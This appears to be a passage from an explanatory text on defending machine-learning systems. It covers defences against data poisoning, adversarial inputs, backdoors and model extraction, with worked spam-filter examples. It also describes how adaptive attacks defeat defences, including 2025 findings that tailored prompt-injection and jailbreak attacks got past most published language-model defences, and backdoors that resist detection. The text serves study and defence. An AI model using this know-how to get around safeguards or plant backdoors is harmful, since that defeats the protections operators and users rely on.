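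Later methods get larger certificates from the same idea. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. An attacker who corrupts a piece reaches a fixed group of models, some of which may already be voting for the label the attacker wants. *Run-Off Election* (2023) uses two rounds of voting, so that models whose first choice did not reach the second round still count in the final decision. The second round makes no difference when there are only two labels, as in a spam filter.

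A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, already limits influence in this way. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) groups it with the partition methods and points out that all of them assume the attacker's examples are a small fraction of the training set.

This defence is probably impractical for language models. To be safe against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text, and all of them would have to agree.

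### Limiting influence with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects individual records and also limits what a poisoner can do. Since changing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^(ε_priv), changing k examples multiplies it by at most e^(k·ε_priv).

The private spam filter with ε_priv = 0.1 needed 7,574 training messages. Suppose it would block a certain legitimate message with probability 1% if nobody tampered with the training data. An attacker who replaces 10 training messages can raise this probability to at most e¹ × 1%, or 2.7%. With 30 replacements the limit is 20%. With 50 it is 148%, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 100%.

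The protection weakens gradually as k grows, whereas a certificate from voting holds in full up to its budget and guarantees nothing beyond it. The bound is a multiple of the learner's own probability of failure, so it is of little use for a message the filter would often get wrong anyway. It is also useful only when ε_priv is small, and NIST observes that large values are common in practice. The US Census Bureau used 19.61 for its 2020 release. At that value, the formula would allow a single changed record to multiply a probability by more than 300 million.

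### Training for altered inputs

For simple rules, an operator can certify an answer by counting. If a spam filter flags any message that contains a listed word, a message with four listed words stays flagged after any three deletions. Neural networks can't be certified this simply. Formal verification programs can prove that a small network gives the same answer for every permitted change, but NIST reports that they scale poorly and support only certain kinds of calculation.

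Adversarial training is the usual method for larger networks. In the form that Papernot and colleagues give, the learner looks for the rule h that minimises

Σᵢ max loss(h(xᵢ + rᵢ), yᵢ),

where the maximum is over all changes rᵢ no larger than some limit c. In practice, training alternates between two steps. A search program alters each training input to make the current network's loss as high as it can, and the learner then adjusts the network to classify the altered input correctly.

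Adversarial training approximates the robust empirical risk minimisation (ERM) that robust PAC learning relies on. The theorems assume that the learner finds the worst permitted input, but for a neural network the search finds a high-loss input that may not be the worst. A network may therefore have a low loss on every input the search produced and still fail on a permitted input that the search missed.

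In an early experiment that Papernot and colleagues describe, adversarial training reduced a digit classifier's error on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%. That test used a fast, single-step attack. According to NIST, training against stronger attacks makes networks more robust, but it takes longer and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs.

Some defences appear to work because they make damaging changes to an input harder to find. An attacker typically finds such a change by computing the gradient, which shows how the network's output would respond to a small change in each pixel. If the defender makes the output almost flat around each training input, the gradient there is too close to zero to show the attacker which way to change the input. But the network still gives wrong answers on inputs a little further away. Papernot and colleagues explain that the attacker can train a substitute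 model without this flattening and find inputs that fool it. Different models often make the same mistakes, so many of these inputs fool the defended network too.

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate for networks too large to verify. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every measurement, and takes the most common answer. With two labels, if the network gives that answer to a share p of all noisy copies, no change of total length less than

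R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius R is 0.64.

Changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The worst case for the defence is a flat boundary between the two answers, at right angles to the attacker's change. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, which is a distance of 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. The correct answer keeps its majority until the attacker moves the centre that far.

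The defender can only estimate p. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the input harder to recognise. The defender therefore usually trains the network on noisy inputs too, but some inputs still get no certificate.

Gaussian noise is suited to defending against small changes to every pixel. Against an attacker who changes a few pixels completely, the defender can instead blank out a random selection of pixels. Levine and Feizi report that this made at least half of the test images in a large collection of photographs safe against changes to 16 pixels, compared with one pixel for an earlier method.

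### Declining to answer

SpamBayes already had an "unsure" category for messages with middling scores, but its scores carried no guarantee. Learning theorists have shown how to choose which messages to leave unclassified so that the classifications of the rest have a proven guarantee.

In 2022, Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced robustly reliable learners, which attach a corruption budget b to each answer. If the attacker has changed at most b training examples, the answer is correct. This is a stronger guarantee than that the attack won't change the answer. The method assumes that H contains a perfect rule, which would make at most b mistakes on the corrupted sample if the attacker changed at most b examples. The learner therefore considers every rule in H that makes at most b mistakes on that sample, and answers only if they all agree.

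Suppose a new message's only candidate word is "lottery". On a corrupted sample of 10,000 messages, the best list that includes "lottery" makes 40 mistakes, and the best list that leaves it out makes 300. If the attacker changed at most 299 messages, the correct list must include "lottery", so the message is certainly spam. If the operator wants protection against 350 changes, lists of both kinds remain possible and the filter has to abstain.

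Rare words get smaller budgets. If only 20 of the 10,000 messages are spam that "casino" alone would catch, an attacker who relabels all 20 can make a list without "casino" fit the altered data perfectly. Balcan and colleagues proved that no learner can do much better than this method. They also showed that computing the answers takes little more than running ERM, which may itself be slow.

Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues dealt in 2020 with an attacker who leaves the training data alone but may submit any inputs at all, without a perturbation set to restrict them. Their learner waits for a batch of incoming messages before it answers. For the 20-word filter, with 7,388 honest training messages, a version of the method goes like this:

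1. Choose any list h that makes no mistakes on the training messages.
2. Look for another list that also makes no mistakes on them, but disagrees with h on more than 5% of the batch, not counting messages already set aside.
3. Set aside every message on which the two lists disagree, and return to step 2. Stop when no such list exists.

The correct list also makes no mistakes on the training messages, so when the procedure stops, the list and h can disagree only on remaining messages that make up at most 5% of the batch. The filter uses h to classify the remaining messages, so it misclassifies at most 5% of the batch, even if an attacker who had seen h wrote every message.

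The filter also has to avoid setting aside too much ordinary mail. Each round removes more than 5% of the batch, so there are at most 19 rounds and 20 lists, including h. With 7,388 training messages, by the PAC bound, there is a 99% probability that every list that fits the sample has a risk of at most 0.25%. The 20 lists together then misclassify at most 5% of ordinary mail, and they can disagree only on those messages.

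If the word list h lacks "casino" and a spammer sends the filter many "casino" messages, the learner finds the list that includes the word and sets those messages aside. For infinite classes, Goldwasser and her co-authors proved that both error rates can fall roughly in proportion to √(d/m) if the batch is as large as the training sample.

Under the guarantee, a disguised message counts as spam only if the correct list still flags it, so a spammer who removes every listed word gets past this filter too. Someone also has to read the messages the filter sets aside, and an attacker can send enough of them to overwhelm the readers.

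### Repairing the model

Most methods of removing a backdoor start by finding it. NIST describes programs that reconstruct the likely trigger by searching for a small pattern that reliably changes a model's answers. Other programs train a second classifier to recognise backdoored models, which can require training thousands of models as examples. The model's owner can then prune the affected parts of the network or train the network further on clean data. These methods have been tested, but they were developed mostly for image classifiers with a fixed trigger and are less reliable when the trigger varies from input to input.

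If an operator can trace the damage to particular training examples, retraining without them removes their influence completely. With a filter that combines the votes of 1,000 models, removing one example means retraining only one model.

A contractor can plant backdoors that no search will find. In 2024, Goldwasser and others showed that an owner can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. In the simplest example, a message is spam if it contains an odd number of certain words. Suppose each candidate word occurs independently with probability one half, and the contractor's filter is wrong on 2% of messages, including any that carry the trigger.

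To classify a message x without showing it to the filter, the owner draws a random message r and makes a second message from x by deleting each word of r that x contains and adding each one it lacks. Under the correct rule, x is spam exactly when only one of r and the second message is spam. Each of these two messages, taken alone, is a random message that the attacker had no part in choosing, so the filter gets at least one wrong with probability at most 4%. After 51 independent attempts, the majority answer is wrong with probability below one in a billion, whatever trigger x contains.

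The proof relies on the structure of the correct rule, but the contractor's filter can be anything that is accurate enough on average. Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of this kind for labels that nearly follow a linear or polynomial function. For labels that depend mainly on a few patterns like the odd-or-even rule, they rebuild the whole model from its answers. Ordinary email and photographs probably lack such structure. The defence also requires 102 runs of the filter for each message in the illustration.

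### Restricting queries

A limit on queries can give a provable guarantee when each answer carries little information. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so if all 1,048,576 word lists are equally likely, an attacker with ten queries identifies the right one with probability at most 1 in 1,024. With 20 queries, they can copy it exactly. The guarantee depends on the operator being able to tell who is asking, which is hard when an attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, as distillers do.

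Operators can also hide confidence values, watch for unusual series of queries or cut off other sources of feedback. Barreno and colleagues mention that spammers can use bounced emails and remotely loaded images to learn whether a message arrived. They also suggest setting a trap by making one kind of attack appear to succeed. A sudden rise in that attack then shows that somebody has been probing. NIST warns that well-resourced attackers can get around query limits and detection of suspicious queries.

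An operator can protect the privacy of training records by adding noise to each answer, but Papernot and colleagues point out that the noise has to grow with the number of queries. They describe a method that avoids this. The operator trains models on separate parts of the private data, as in the voting defence. These models label a set of public examples by a noisy vote, and a new model learns from those labels. Customers query only the new model, so the privacy loss depends on how many public examples the vote labelled and doesn't grow with the number of customer queries.

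### Attackers who adapt

Defences supported only by test results often fail when an attacker knows how they work. NIST reports that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and that Florian Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 other defences by designing attacks for each one. Attackers also defeated defences in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and a server tries to exclude malicious updates. The attackers computed their updates under the constraint that they pass the server's test.

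Evidence from 2025 on language models was similar. Researchers tailored attacks to published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its restrictions. The attacks got past most of the defences tested, including many that had stopped almost every attack in their developers' own tests. Those tests had often used a fixed collection of known attacks, so they did not show how the defences would handle new ones.

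The 2026 evidence on defences against model extraction is less clear. Liu and colleagues found that the rankings of attacks shift, so a defence that stops the strongest attack on one measure may not stop an attacker with a different aim. Anthropic's early results against distillers are encouraging, but the company is evaluating its own defences, and distillers can change their methods.

A certificate holds against adaptive attacks within its budget, because the proof covers every attack of that size. Testing is still useful to check that the software does what the proof assumes. NIST recommends such tests for differential privacy. Auditors plant unusual records in the training data and measure how well they can detect those records after training. The proof gives an upper limit on what the model can leak, and the audit gives a lower one. If the lower limit is above the upper one, there is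 a mistake in the software or the proof.

### Are the budgets realistic?

Critics object that certificates cover attacks nobody would carry out. *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) notes that a real attacker's options can go well beyond the small, measured changes that most researchers study. A change at the radius of 0.64, spread evenly over a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, alters each value by about 1.5 of the 255 steps on the brightness scale. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector had classified as uncertain, and identified 100 as attempts at evasion. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images, all of which change pixel values by far more than 1.5 steps.

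Defenders of certificates reply that a method with no stated threat model can fail without anyone noticing. An operator who relies on RONI sees good accuracy on the quiz set while a focused attack blocks a single important message. Testing on clean data likewise does not reveal a backdoor. With a certificate, the operator at least knows how large an attack would have to be before the answer could change.

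A certificate does not detect when an attack exceeds the size it covers. If a spam filter's vote is 620 to 380, the 120th inserted message can overturn it, and that message looks like any other. A certificate is therefore most useful where the operator can enforce the limit by other means. If the operator accepts only one training message from each verified account, a spammer would need at least 120 accounts to overturn that vote. No operator can make a phisher keep an image within 0.64 of the original, so a smoothing radius is better evidence of a classifier's stability than of its security.

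Even an enforceable budget can be too small. With a certificate for nine images, as on CIFAR-10, the operator would have to check contributors carefully enough to let through no more than nine false accounts. An operator who could do that would need the certificate much less.
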